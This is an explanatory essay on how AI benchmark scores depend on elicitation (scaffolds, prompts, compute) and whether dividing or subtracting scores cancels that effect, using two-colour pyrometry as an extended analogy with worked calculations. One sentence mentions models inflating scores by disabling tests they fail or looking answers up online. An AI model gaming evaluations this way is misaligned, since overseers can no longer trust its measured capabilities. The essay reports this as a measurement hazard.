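# Ratios and differences of benchmark scores: when they cancel the effect of elicitation and when they do not

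## What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, and researchers use it to measure what an AI model can do. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model solved. It depends on both the model and the test set-up: the instructions the testers wrote, the tools they supplied and the number of attempts they allowed. A poor set-up can make a good model score badly. If two scores come from the same set-up, dividing one by the other or subtracting one from the other might remove the effect of the set-up and leave information about the model.

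The idea comes from thermometry. A two-colour pyrometer takes the ratio of a hot surface's brightness at two wavelengths. Under the right conditions, the ratio cancels the surface's unknown emissivity (how strongly it radiates compared with an ideal emitter). The analogy to benchmark scores is still being tested, and nobody seems to have proposed the score ratio as an established method.

### An agent that books flights

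Suppose a customer types: book me the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday. A language model can't do this alone. It takes text in and puts text out, and as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, it has no memory between calls, and it can output a request to use a tool but needs other software to carry the request out. That other software is the scaffold. It puts the customer's message into a prompt along with descriptions of a search tool and a booking tool, runs the searches that the model requests, feeds the results back, and goes round again until the model stops or the budget runs out. Model and scaffold together make an agent. (Usage is messy. Hugging Face separates the "scaffolding" of instructions and tool descriptions from the "harness" that runs the loop, while many developers use one word for everything that isn't the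 model. "Scaffold" will do for both.)

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent asked to book a flight. The agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but it succeeds only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. The score is the share of successes over, say, a hundred such requests, each run several times because the outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together.

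Capability is the underlying ability that the score is meant to measure. People usually care about this and not about the test: as Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, puts it, users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and its result on any particular mathematics benchmark matters only as evidence of that. Nobody observes capability directly. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark result is therefore an inference, and that most testers leave its assumptions unstated. The simplest theory, which goes back to human testing in the early twentieth century, takes a score to be a true score plus random error. Jo and Wilson think this is too kind to AI models, and for the result φ on one task they write

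φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

Here θ is the model's true level on the task, s(x) is the effect of the task's phrasing, r(h) is the effect of settings such as the randomness of the output, g(c) is the effect of context such as the standing instructions, and ε is random error. Running the test a thousand more times averages out ε but leaves the other terms unchanged.

### Why the testers do not know how much they are missing

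Elicitation is everything that testers do to draw out a model's capability, including the scaffold, prompts, computing budget and answer format. The elicitation factor is how much imperfect elicitation changes the score.

Suppose the flight agent scores 40%. If the model would reach 80% in the best scaffold anyone could build, this scaffold halves its score. If it would reach 50%, this scaffold lowers its score by a fifth. The 40% is equally consistent with both. To work out the factor, the testers would need to know the score under perfect elicitation, and then they would no longer need the factor.

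Many of the causes are mundane. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments that test AI, lists unclear prompts, low reasoning-effort settings, refusals, and companies serving a degraded version of the model because of compression or a faulty template. The scaffold can matter more than any of these. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says that the same model can appear competent in one scaffold and incapable in another because scaffolds differ in what they let the model see and do.

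The effect of budgets is easier to isolate, because testers can vary them and observe how scores change. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models read and write ten to a thousand times more text than usual. Scores on several benchmarks, including the expert-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath, kept rising well past the point where published tests normally stop. Even a plateau doesn't prove that a model has reached its best score, because a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also cause one.

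This is why scores are often read as lower bounds. If the agent books the flight, the model can book that flight, at least with this much help; if it fails, the fault may lie in the set-up. McFadyen and colleagues claim only a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This differs from the lower-bound reading mostly in wording, since maximum effort may give the highest score across the available effort settings, but a better scaffold could still beat it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) draws a more useful distinction, between an agent's average performance and the best it can achieve with enough resources to get past incidental failures such as a CAPTCHA.

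The lower-bound reading, however, holds only if the model earned its successes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which an agent must fetch trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service, clean them and submit them. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold did all the hard parts of the test: it retried failed requests, paged through results, removed duplicates and submitted the records. The grader also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues left those decisions to the models and compared the submissions with the true records, scores ranged from 0.974 down to 0.000.

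So a scaffold can raise a score as well as lower it. In the original numbers, Kimi's score divided by Claude's is exactly 1, which cancels the scaffold's effect completely, but the scores contained little else to recover.

Scores can also be too high because a model finds the answers online, disables tests it is failing, or saw the test questions during training, which is called contamination. Testers can inflate scores too, by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result. A score is a lower bound only after someone has ruled out these problems.

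### Three scales for one score

A benchmark score can be written as a probability of success p, so a score of 40% is p = 0.4. The percentage scale uses p itself, and the logarithmic scale uses its natural logarithm, ln p. The log-odds scale uses ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For a score of 40%, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3, and the log-odds are −0.41.

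| Score | Odds | Logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| 40% | 0.67 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| 80% | 4.00 | −0.22 | 1.39 |

Whether an improvement from 40% to 80% is larger than one from 20% to 40% depends on the scale. Both are doublings, so they are equal on a logarithmic scale, at 0.69 each. In percentage points, the improvement from 40% to 80% is twice as large (40 against 20), and in log-odds it is also larger (1.79 against 0.98).

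Subtracting the logarithms of two scores is equivalent to dividing the scores, and subtracting their log-odds is equivalent to dividing their odds. Choosing between a ratio and a difference therefore means choosing the scale on which to subtract, and that scale has to match how elicitation changes scores. If a bad scaffold loses a fixed fraction of successes, it lowers the logarithm of the score by a constant. If it makes every task harder by the same amount, log-odds may be the better scale.

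Log-odds treat success and failure symmetrically, unlike ratios of scores. An agent at 40% succeeds twice as often as an agent at 20%, but it fails three-quarters as often (60% against 80%), so the size of the gap depends on which outcome is counted. In log-odds, swapping success for failure only flips the sign. Log-odds are also the natural unit of item response theory, the statistical approach behind many standardized exams. Its simplest model sets the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Log-odds are undefined at both 0% and 100%, while the logarithm of a score is undefined only at 0%.

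### Why twice the score need not mean twice the capability

A score of 40% is twice a score of 20%, because the agent booked twice as many flights. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts this but denies that the ratio carries over to capability. "Twice as much" needs a scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius isn't the absence of heat. A benchmark score has a true zero, which is no tasks solved, but a model that solves none of the tasks usually still has some ability. Anthropic advises teams that build and test agents that, with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many attempts most often means the task is broken.

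Lewis's deeper objection is that the curve linking score to capability could have almost any shape. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. For making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative. A higher score still generally suggests a better model, but the size of the gap between two scores doesn't show how much better.

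Changing only the rule for counting successes can greatly change the ratio of two agents' scores. Anthropic describes an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, and so succeeds on all of three attempts only about 42% of the time. Suppose a second, hypothetical agent succeeds on 50% of attempts, attempts are independent, and every task is equally hard. The first agent then scores 1.5 times as much as the second on single attempts, 3.4 times as much if all three attempts must succeed (42% against 12.5%), and 1.1 times as much if one success in three is enough. The ratio of their odds of success also changes, from 3 to 5.1 to 9 under the same three rules.

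Lewis considers whether a better scale could fix this. If each question is a contest between model and benchmark, a model that scores 50% has twice the winning odds of a model that scores 33%, and odds have a true zero and true multiples. But these odds measure strength at answering the benchmark's questions, which leaves open how that strength relates to strength at mathematics. The data also don't settle which scale to use. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, fitted its scores with an S-shaped curve (in effect, log-odds) and with a straight line cut off at the ends (in effect, percentages). Lewis reports that the curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the line 86.8%, a difference too small to justify choosing one over the other.

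Vaintrob and Lewis disagree about whether more natural units would help. In *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, Vaintrob distrusts scores from mixed sets of tasks but is less concerned about measures such as the time horizon of the research organization METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Lewis objects to these measures too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so anyone who treats minutes as units of capability must accept that one version update was a larger advance than all the progress from nothing to Opus 4.5. That seems a fair objection to treating minutes as units of capability, but the figures are still valid as measures of task length. Similarly, an airline that earns a fixed fee per completed flight booking can correctly call the 40% agent twice as good.

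Vaintrob also makes the published remark closest to the score-ratio idea, noting that ratios can help cancel "sketchy units". This is right if the only unknown is the size of the unit, because when a score equals a constant times capability, division removes the constant. Division doesn't correct for a nonlinear relationship between score and capability. Vaintrob notes one such case, that the ratio means little near a benchmark's ceiling, where all the models bunch together.

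### Three comparisons that look alike

The same division can answer quite different questions, depending on which two scores go into it.

Suppose a model takes two benchmarks in the same scaffold and scores 40% on flights and 20% on hotels. Taking the ratio would cancel what the scores share, which is the scaffold's effect and whatever general ability raises both. If the scaffold halves both scores, the fully elicited scores are 80% and 40%; if it lowers both by a fifth, they are 50% and 25%. The ratio is appealing because it is 2 in either case. But if the scaffold halves the flight score and lowers the hotel score by only a fifth, the fully elicited scores are 80% and 25%, and their ratio is 3.2, while the measured ratio is still 2. The difference between the two elicitation factors, which does not cancel, is the mismatch. Even with no mismatch, the ratio doesn't show how capable the model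 is, since a nearly useless model that scores 4% and 2% also has a ratio of 2.

Testers might instead run two models on the flight benchmark in the same scaffold. The two scores then share the scaffold's effect and the difficulty of the tasks, and if those cancel, the gap between the models remains. McFadyen and colleagues built their main experiment this way, with six models on five benchmarks in a single scaffold. But the elicitation factor can still differ between models in the same scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues found that a fixed budget can understate newer models more than older ones, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do. Giving every model the same prompt is a different experiment from giving each model its best prompt.

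The remaining case compares one model's scores on two versions of the same question, such as an arithmetic problem before and after someone changes the names in it. Both scores depend on the scaffold and on the model's skill at that kind of problem, and the comparison is meant to cancel both. Kearns cites several studies in which apparently meaningless rewording shifted scores drastically. A tester who wants to isolate that shift, or to look for signs of contamination, is treating capability as a nuisance variable.

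Taking the ratio or difference of two scores removes whatever they have in common. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing whether the scores share only the effect of elicitation or also some of the capability being measured.

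## Two-colour pyrometry: a ratio that works, and its price

The ratio of the two signals in a two-colour pyrometer can cancel emissivity without cancelling temperature because temperature affects the signals unequally. The difference is small, though, so most of the information about temperature cancels too.

Every object above absolute zero gives off radiation, and it gives off more as it gets hotter. An ideal emitter, called a blackbody, gives off the most radiation possible at a given temperature. The emissivity of a real surface is the fraction of a blackbody's radiation that it gives off at a given wavelength. An engineer who points a detector at a dim surface can't tell whether the surface is cool or just a poor emitter.

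A contact thermometer would measure the surface temperature directly, but often it can't be used. Khan, Allemand and Eagar (1991), in *Noncontact temperature measurement. I. Interpolation based techniques*, give the examples of steel plate moving through a casting line and molten silicon, which dissolves most materials. Handbook values of emissivity can be unreliable too. According to *A Review of Thermal Spectral Imaging Methods*, emissivity can vary widely between specimens of the same material, depending on roughness, oxidation, grain size, porosity and angle of view.

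### How the division works

For hot surfaces and short wavelengths, the brightness L of a surface follows Wien's approximation:

L = ε · C · λ⁻⁵ · e^(−c₂/(λT))

Here ε is the emissivity, λ is the wavelength in micrometres (µm), T is the temperature in kelvins, and C and c₂ are constants, with c₂ equal to 14,388 µm K. Khan and colleagues say the approximation is within 1% of the exact law as long as λ times T is below about 3,125 µm K. The signal is the emissivity multiplied by a known function of wavelength and temperature, so one measurement can't determine both the emissivity and the temperature.

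Now measure the brightness at a second, longer wavelength and divide the first signal by the second. The constant C cancels, and taking logarithms gives

ln(L₁/L₂) = ln(ε₁/ε₂) + 5 ln(λ₂/λ₁) − c₂/(ΛT), where Λ = λ₁λ₂/(λ₂ − λ₁)

If the emissivity is the same at both wavelengths, whether it is 0.9 or 0.2, the first term on the right is zero. The second term depends only on the wavelengths, which the engineer chose, so temperature is the only unknown left. A surface whose emissivity doesn't vary with wavelength is called grey, and the grey-body assumption is that the measured surface is grey, at least at the two wavelengths used.

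The ratio of the two signals still depends on temperature because the signal at the shorter wavelength rises by a larger percentage as the surface gets hotter. For example, when a grey surface is heated from 1,500 K to 1,600 K, its signal at 0.9 µm rises by 95% and its signal at 1.0 µm rises by 82%, so their ratio rises by 6.9%. Both wavelengths are just beyond visible red. If both signals had risen by 95%, the ratio would have stayed the same and could not have been used to measure temperature. The method works only if the unwanted factor is equal in both signals and the quantity of interest affects them unequally. A pair of test scores would have to meet the same two conditions.

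### What a small mismatch costs

The ratio rises by only 6.9%, while each signal nearly doubles. If the emissivities differ by a few percent, the pyrometer can't distinguish that difference from a large change in temperature.

The size of the error follows from the equation above. A pyrometer that assumes a grey surface sets ln(ε₁/ε₂) to zero and calculates a ratio temperature, T_ratio. Subtracting its version of the equation from the true one gives

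1/T − 1/T_ratio = Λ ln(ε₁/ε₂) / c₂

A single-colour pyrometer has to assume a value for the emissivity itself, and its error has the same form:

1/T − 1/T_single = λ ln(ε/ε_assumed) / c₂

In the NASA course *Understanding Radiation Thermometry*, Risch (2015) calls Λ the equivalent wavelength because it replaces λ when the method changes from one colour to two. For wavelengths of 0.9 and 1.0 µm, Λ is 9 µm, ten times the shorter wavelength.

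Suppose the true temperature is 1,500 K and the emissivity is 5% higher at 0.9 µm than at 1.0 µm. The ratio temperature is then 1,572 K, 72 K too high. If a single-colour pyrometer at 0.9 µm uses an emissivity that is 5% too low, it shows 1,507 K, an error of only 7 K.

The ratio can still be worth using because the two 5% errors are not equally likely. An engineer may have little idea what the emissivity is but good reason to think it's nearly the same at two neighbouring wavelengths. In this example the ratio is more accurate only if the mismatch, ln(ε₁/ε₂), is less than about a tenth of the error in the common emissivity, ln(ε/ε_assumed), ignoring signs. If the engineer's value for the emissivity could be wrong by a factor of two, the ratio is the better choice as long as the two emissivities agree within about 7%. If the value is good to 20%, they have to agree within 2%. In general the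 break-even fraction, about a tenth here, is λ₁/Λ, the gap between the wavelengths divided by the longer one.

In one of Risch's worked examples, the two-colour ratio is more accurate than a single uncorrected detector. Detectors at 0.5 and 0.6 µm, calibrated on a blackbody, read 2,800 K and 2,750 K for a surface that is really at 3,304 K. The emissivities are low, 0.209 and 0.232, and their ratio is 0.9. Using the ratio of the two signals and assuming a grey surface gives 3,080 K, which is 224 K too low. That's a large error for a 10% mismatch, but the 0.5 µm detector alone, with no correction for emissivity, is 504 K too low. If the engineer had known the emissivity to within 10%, the single detector, corrected for it, would have been far more accurate than the uncorrected ratio.

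The error is larger at longer wavelengths. Risch repeats the calculation at 4 and 8 µm with the same two readings and the same 10% mismatch, using the exact law because Wien's approximation no longer holds there, and the error grows to 1,144 K.

### Dirt, smoke and glass

The case for the ratio is strongest when something other than the surface dims the light. A dirty window that passes half the light at both wavelengths has the same effect as halving both emissivities, so it cancels in the ratio. Reichel (2020), in *Development and Validation of an Algorithm for Emissivity-Corrected Pyrometry*, treats smoke the same way, as a filter that reduces all wavelengths by one factor. She also notes that when a hot object is too small to fill the detector's field of view and the background is cold, both signals are reduced by the same factor.

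These losses can be large. The manufacturer's guide *Two-colour pyrometers* claims correct readings when the object is up to 80% smaller than the measured area. If a wire at 1,500 K fills a fifth of the view, an uncorrected single-colour pyrometer at 0.9 µm reads almost 200 K too low. By the break-even rule, the ratio would still be the better choice with a mismatch of 17%.

But dust, steam or the window can pass the two wavelengths unequally. The pyrometer maker Optris warns that this changes the apparent emissivity ratio and causes the same kind of error as a non-grey surface. Suppose an oil film on the window passes 80% of the light at 0.9 µm and 84% at 1.0 µm. A two-colour reading of a grey surface at 1,500 K is then 66 K too low, while a single-colour reading at 0.9 µm, with the right emissivity, is only 31 K too low. If the film passes 84% at 0.9 µm and 80% at 1.0 µm, the two-colour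 reading is 72 K too high. The single-colour reading is still too low, because uncorrected light loss always lowers it. The engineer can't tell whether the two-colour reading is too high or too low without knowing which wavelength lost more light.

*Two-colour pyrometers* shows both cases with real glass. A protective glass that passed 93% of the light evenly lowered the single-colour readings but left the ratio temperature almost constant. A cheap laminated glass noticeably shifted the ratio temperature as well. The guide suggests an easy test: hold the glass in front of the pyrometer during a measurement and see whether the two-colour temperature changes.

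Division also does not remove anything that adds to the signals instead of multiplying them. A cool workpiece in a hot furnace reflects the glow of the walls, and both detectors pick up this reflection along with the workpiece's own radiation. According to the guide, the reflection affects a two-colour pyrometer much as it affects a single-colour one.

### Why closer wavelengths do not fix the mismatch

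Risch describes a trade-off in choosing the gap between the two wavelengths. A smaller gap makes the assumed emissivity ratio more accurate, because the emissivities are likely to differ less, but it also increases Λ, which magnifies any remaining error. Khan and colleagues introduce the method in similar terms.

The first half of that trade-off is weaker than it sounds. Suppose emissivity falls steadily with wavelength, by the same proportion for every step, and is again 5% higher at 0.9 µm than at 1.0 µm. For a surface at 1,500 K, the formula gives these errors:

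| Wavelengths (µm) | Λ (µm) | Emissivity mismatch | Error from the mismatch | Error if the first signal is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 1.00 | 2.3 | 15.8% | 55 K | 4 K |
| 0.90 and 1.00 | 9 | 5.0% | 72 K | 14 K |
| 0.95 and 1.00 | 19 | 2.5% | 76 K | 30 K |
| 0.99 and 1.00 | 99 | 0.5% | 80 K | 172 K |

Halving the gap between the two wavelengths roughly halves the emissivity mismatch but also roughly doubles Λ, so the two changes offset each other. As the gap narrows, the emissivity error settles near 80 K instead of shrinking to zero, because it depends on how steeply emissivity changes with wavelength, and a narrower gap doesn't reduce that slope. The effect of a small measurement error, however, keeps growing.

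Khan and colleagues found the same thing in their simulations. They multiplied theoretical blackbody brightness by published emissivities for chromium and molybdenum, then increased the gap between the wavelengths from 0.0125 to 0.1 µm. Without noise, the gap had little effect on the calculated temperature.

Krapez (2025), in *Multiwavelength thermometry without a priori emissivity information*, quotes many papers that justify the grey-body assumption by the closeness of the wavelengths, and he rejects that argument. Two close wavelengths will have close emissivities, but a wide range of temperatures fits the measurements, and assuming the emissivities are equal picks out one of them. He accepts the assumption only when an experiment has shown that the emissivities are equal.

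A wide gap between the wavelengths is still risky. The 0.7 and 1.0 µm pair does best in the table because the emissivity was assumed to fall steadily with wavelength, and a real metal's emissivity may curve or jump over that range. But an engineer who has measured the emissivity ratio has little reason to put the wavelengths very close together.

### Noise and extra colours

Noise is a practical problem even at ordinary gaps. Khan and colleagues added random noise of only 0.2% to their simulated signals, for a target at 1,000 K and wavelengths 0.0125 µm apart, and the uncertainty of the temperature rose considerably. The formula predicts this, because at about 1 µm such a small gap makes Λ about 81 µm, so a 0.2% error in one signal shifts the result by 11 K. *Measuring the Cooling Behavior of Melt Pools in L-PBF by Pyrometry* compared pyrometers with a thermocouple in a metal 3D printing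 experiment. One pyrometer stayed within 2% of the thermocouple, but a temperature calculated from the combined signals of two others scattered widely, possibly because the signals were noisy below 1,000 °C.

With a third colour and equally spaced wavelengths, an engineer can multiply the outer two signals and divide by the square of the middle one. The emissivities then cancel if ε₁ε₃ = ε₂², which is a looser condition than greyness. A steady fall in emissivity like the one in the table would cancel completely.

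Almost all of the temperature dependence cancels as well. For wavelengths of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 µm, the equivalent of Λ is 171 µm. At 1,500 K, if one of the outer signals is 1% too high, the result is more than 300 K too high, compared with 14 K for the two-colour ratio of 0.9 and 1.0 µm. Any curvature in the emissivity is magnified just as much.

Khan and colleagues simulated measurements with two, three and four colours, using the emissivities of real metals. Even without noise, the extra colours did not help, and no metal gave an error below about 4%. With noise, three colours did worse than two, and four did worse again. They recommend two colours to anyone who uses a ratio at all. They also report that the calculated temperature tended to diverge at some wavelength for every emissivity curve they examined. This is consistent with the error formula, in which T_ratio becomes infinite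 when ln(ε₁/ε₂) reaches c₂/(ΛT), although in the 1,500 K example ε₁ would have to be 2.9 times ε₂.

Another approach is to keep all the separate signals, perhaps eight or more, and have a computer search for the temperature and emissivities that fit them. Krapez counted at least 101 journal papers that claim to do this with no prior information about emissivity. He objects that eight signals give only eight equations for nine unknowns, the eight emissivities and the temperature. One can pick almost any temperature, divide each signal by the blackbody value for that temperature, and get emissivities that fit perfectly.

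Krapez invited 21 research teams to try their methods on data whose origin they didn't know, and received seven responses. For one material, five methods gave temperatures between 878 K and 929 K. But every temperature from 878 K to 1,090 K fitted the data exactly, with emissivities between 0.1 and 1. Krapez declines to name a correct answer because any of these temperatures could have produced the data. No method could have passed such a test. The argument seems right, though, and he concedes that it didn't need a test.

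It also applies to Reichel's algorithm, which uses only the two signals of an ordinary two-colour pyrometer. The algorithm guesses one emissivity, calculates the temperature and then the other emissivity, and checks the result against the ratio of the signals. But the ratio adds no information to the two signals, so with exact data every guess passes the check.

### What engineers do about surfaces that are not grey

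Every remedy that works uses information from outside the two signals. Sometimes knowing the material is enough. According to the trade magazine Thermal Processing, the ratio method worked for graphite and other heat-resistant materials but not for metals, whose emissivity typically changes with wavelength. Steel is a partial exception because its surface can become grey as it oxidizes, as Reichel notes. But while the oxide is growing, the reading may change even if the temperature doesn't.

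Others look for two wavelengths at which the emissivities match, as *Flash Smelting Copper Concentrates Spectral Emission Measurements* does for burning copper ore. *Development and Application of an Optoelectronic Sensor for Flame Monitoring* uses 0.65 and 0.75 µm for a similar flame, drops emissivity from the formula, and concludes that accuracy will depend only on the noise in the signals. That conclusion follows only if the flame has the same emissivity at both wavelengths.

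If the emissivities differ by a constant ratio, the engineer can measure the ratio and enter it into the pyrometer. In Risch's example, entering 0.9 recovers the true 3,304 K. But to keep the error below 10 K in the 1,500 K example, the engineer must know the ratio to within about 0.7%.

Khan and colleagues suggest calculating the emissivity ratio at a place or moment where the temperature is already known, such as the edge of a pool of molten metal, which is at the melting point. The engineer then uses that ratio for all other readings. This works even if both emissivities change with temperature, as long as their ratio doesn't. In simulations where the ratio drifted, the error ranged from 10 K to 200 K, depending on how differently the two emissivities changed with temperature. Adding 0.5% noise made individual readings less certain but had little effect on their average.

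Another ratio needs no grey-body assumption. Krapez shows that if an engineer measures one surface at a single wavelength at two temperatures, and its emissivity stays the same, dividing the two signals removes the emissivity. The ratio gives the difference between 1/T₂ and 1/T₁, so the engineer must know one temperature to find the other.

When engineers don't know the emissivity ratio directly, they can use a model of how emissivity varies with wavelength instead. *Development of A Multi-Spectral Pyrometry Sensor for High-Speed Transient Surface-Temperature Measurements* mentions standard formulas of this kind for soot in flames. With more than two wavelengths, engineers usually choose a shape for the emissivity curve, such as a straight line, and compute the temperature that best fits the measurements.

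A good fit is weak evidence that the temperature is right. Krapez calls the procedure a "shape-finder" because it returns whichever temperature makes the emissivities look most like the chosen shape. For part of the data on another material in his test, a straight line fitted perfectly and gave 1,050 K, but the full data were compatible with any temperature from 998 K to 1,285 K. To trust the 1,050 K, one would need separate measurements showing that a straight line describes the material's emissivity accurately, and better than any of the other curves that fit the same signals.

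## Two benchmarks under a simple model

The pyrometer's two conditions carry over to test scores. Suppose a model with capability θ takes two benchmarks in the same scaffold. With perfect elicitation, it would succeed on a share p₁(θ) of the tasks in one and p₂(θ) in the other. Suppose also that the scaffold loses a fixed fraction of those successes, so that each measured score s equals the perfect score multiplied by an elicitation factor e. This is the multiplier form. Taking logarithms, and writing f for the logarithm of p, gives for benchmark k

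ln s_k = ln e_k + f_k(θ)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ln(s₁/s₂) = ln(e₁/e₂) + f₁(θ) − f₂(θ)

If the two factors are equal, the first term on the right is zero, however bad the scaffold is. The rest depends only on capability, so a tester who knows the two curves can look up the θ that matches the measured ratio.

The lookup works only if f₁ − f₂ changes with θ. The two benchmarks therefore need different sensitivities, f₁′ and f₂′, where f′ is the rate at which the logarithm of a score rises with capability. If a better model gained the same percentage on both benchmarks, the ratio would be the same for every model.

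There are three unknowns here (e₁, e₂ and θ) and only two scores, so the tester has to assume that the factors are equal. When they are not, the estimate of θ is wrong by approximately

ln(e₁/e₂) / (f₁′ − f₂′)

As in the pyrometer's error formula, a small difference in sensitivity magnifies the mismatch.

### A worked example

A common choice for p is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

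p = 1 / (1 + exp(d − θ))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals d, and each extra unit of capability adds 1 to the log-odds of success. Let benchmark 1 have difficulty 2 and benchmark 2 have difficulty 0.

A model with θ = 1 would score 0.269 on the harder benchmark and 0.731 on the easier one, a ratio of 0.368. If the scaffold multiplies both scores by 0.6, they fall to 0.161 and 0.439, but the ratio is still 0.368. A tester who ignored elicitation and relied on one score would estimate θ as 0.35 from the harder benchmark or −0.25 from the easier one, while a tester who used the ratio would get exactly 1. The second tester could then find the factor of 0.6 by dividing the observed score on the easier benchmark, 0.439, by the 0.731 expected at θ = 1.

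Subtracting the percentages would not have canceled the factor. It multiplies the gap between the two scores as well, so the gap shrinks from 46 points to 28.

Suppose elicitation is perfect on the easier benchmark but loses 10% of the successes on the harder one. For this logistic curve, the sensitivity f′ is the failure rate, 1 − p, which is 0.731 on the harder benchmark and 0.269 on the easier one. The formula gives an error of ln(0.9)/0.462, or −0.23, which puts the estimate at about 0.77. Solving the equation exactly gives about the same estimate. If the scaffold loses 10% of the successes on the easier benchmark instead, the estimate is 1.23, so a worse scaffold makes the model look better.

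The ratio is sometimes less accurate than a single score. With the 10% loss on the harder benchmark, that benchmark's score alone would have given 0.86, which is closer to the truth than the ratio's 0.77. By the first-order formula, the ratio is more accurate than the harder benchmark's score alone only if the mismatch, ln(e₁/e₂), is smaller than about 63% of ln e₁, ignoring signs. For the pyrometer with wavelengths of 0.9 and 1.0 µm, the limit was about a tenth. This pair of benchmarks tolerates a much larger mismatch because their difficulties are far apart, which makes their sensitivities differ a lot.

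Poor elicitation also makes the estimate less precise, even when its effect cancels, because there are fewer successes to count. If each benchmark has 500 tasks, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.17 with perfect elicitation and about 0.25 when elicitation multiplies both scores by 0.6.

### When both scores are very low or very high

In the example, the model's capability was halfway between the two difficulties, where the ratio works best. The table uses the same two benchmarks for models of other capabilities. The last column gives the estimate of θ when only the score on the harder benchmark falls 10% short.

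| True θ | Easier score | Harder score | Ratio | Estimate after a 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.137 | none |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.151 | −5.5 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.238 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.368 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 3.88 |

When both scores are near zero, an increase in capability multiplies them by almost the same amount, so the ratio stays close to 0.135. In the top row, the 10% shortfall pushes the ratio below 0.135, which no value of θ can produce. When both scores are near 1, neither can rise much, and the ratio stays close to 1. The 10% shortfall then makes a model with θ = 6 look like one with θ = 3.88.

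Choosing benchmarks with very different difficulties widens the useful range, but the harder benchmark's score may then depend on only a few successes. Such benchmarks may also be less likely to share an elicitation factor, since harder tasks often need more tools and more time.

### When the scaffold lowers effective capability

A poor scaffold may not lose a fixed fraction of successes. It may make the model behave like a weaker model, which fails many hard tasks but still gets nearly all the easy ones right. In this shift form, elicitation adds an amount δ, usually negative, to capability, and a benchmark of difficulty d has the score

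s = 1 / (1 + exp(d − θ − δ))

A model with θ = 1 and no shift scores 0.269 and 0.731 on the two benchmarks, and so does a model with θ = 2 and a shift of −1. No ratio, difference or other calculation from the two scores can therefore distinguish these models. Adding more benchmarks would not help if the shift were the same on all of them.

In the shift form, the log-odds of each score are θ + δ − d. Subtracting one benchmark's log-odds from the other's removes δ, but it also removes θ, because both log-odds have the same sensitivity to capability. Only the difference between the two difficulties remains, which is 2 for every model in every scaffold. The difference in log-odds therefore fails the pyrometer's second condition completely.

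We also cannot tell from scores alone whether a scaffold changed the difficulty of every task by the same amount or changed the model's ability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which applied item response theory to AI systems playing games and solving other tasks, points out that ability and difficulty enter the logistic formula only as a difference. Making every task one unit harder therefore has the same effect on the scores as making the model one unit weaker.

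Resolving this requires other information, such as the same model's scores in a scaffold known to work well. Comparing two models in one scaffold would also cancel the shift, but it would measure the gap between the models, not the capability of either.

### When losses add up with every step

Agents work in steps, and a scaffold can ruin a run at any of them, for instance by cutting off a tool's output. Suppose every step has a 2% chance of ruining a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Then 81.7% of those runs still succeed if the task takes 10 steps, but only 36.4% if it takes 50, so the same fault reduces the success rate by a much larger factor on long tasks.

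If ℓ is the loss per step and n_k is the number of steps in benchmark k, then

ln s_k = n_k ln(1 − ℓ) + f_k(θ)

This is the multiplier form with unequal factors, so the plain ratio does not cancel the effect of elicitation. If the harder benchmark takes 50 steps and the easier one takes 10, a model with θ = 1 scores 0.098 on the harder benchmark and 0.597 on the easier one. A tester who assumed equal factors would estimate θ as −1.37.

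But the losses are unequal in a known way, because the harder benchmark has five times as many steps. Multiplying the logarithm of the easier score by five before subtracting gives

ln s₁ − 5 ln s₂ = f₁(θ) − 5 f₂(θ)

The equation no longer contains the loss per step, so the tester doesn't need to know that it was 2%. In general, the weight is n₁/n₂. Solving the equation for the model above gives θ = 1 again.

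The step counts have to be right, though. If the harder benchmark takes 40 steps but the tester believes it takes 50, the estimate is 0.72. A 1% error in the easier score now also causes a 5% error in the estimate.

The weighted difference falls as θ rises to about 2.5, then rises slightly. For example, a model with θ = 2 that loses 2% per step scores 0.182 and 0.720, and so does a model with θ = 3.3 that loses 2.9% per step. Both explanations of the scores are plausible, and the weighted difference doesn't distinguish between them. After any weighting, we have to check again that the sensitivities differ, and do so over the whole range of capabilities that the model might have.

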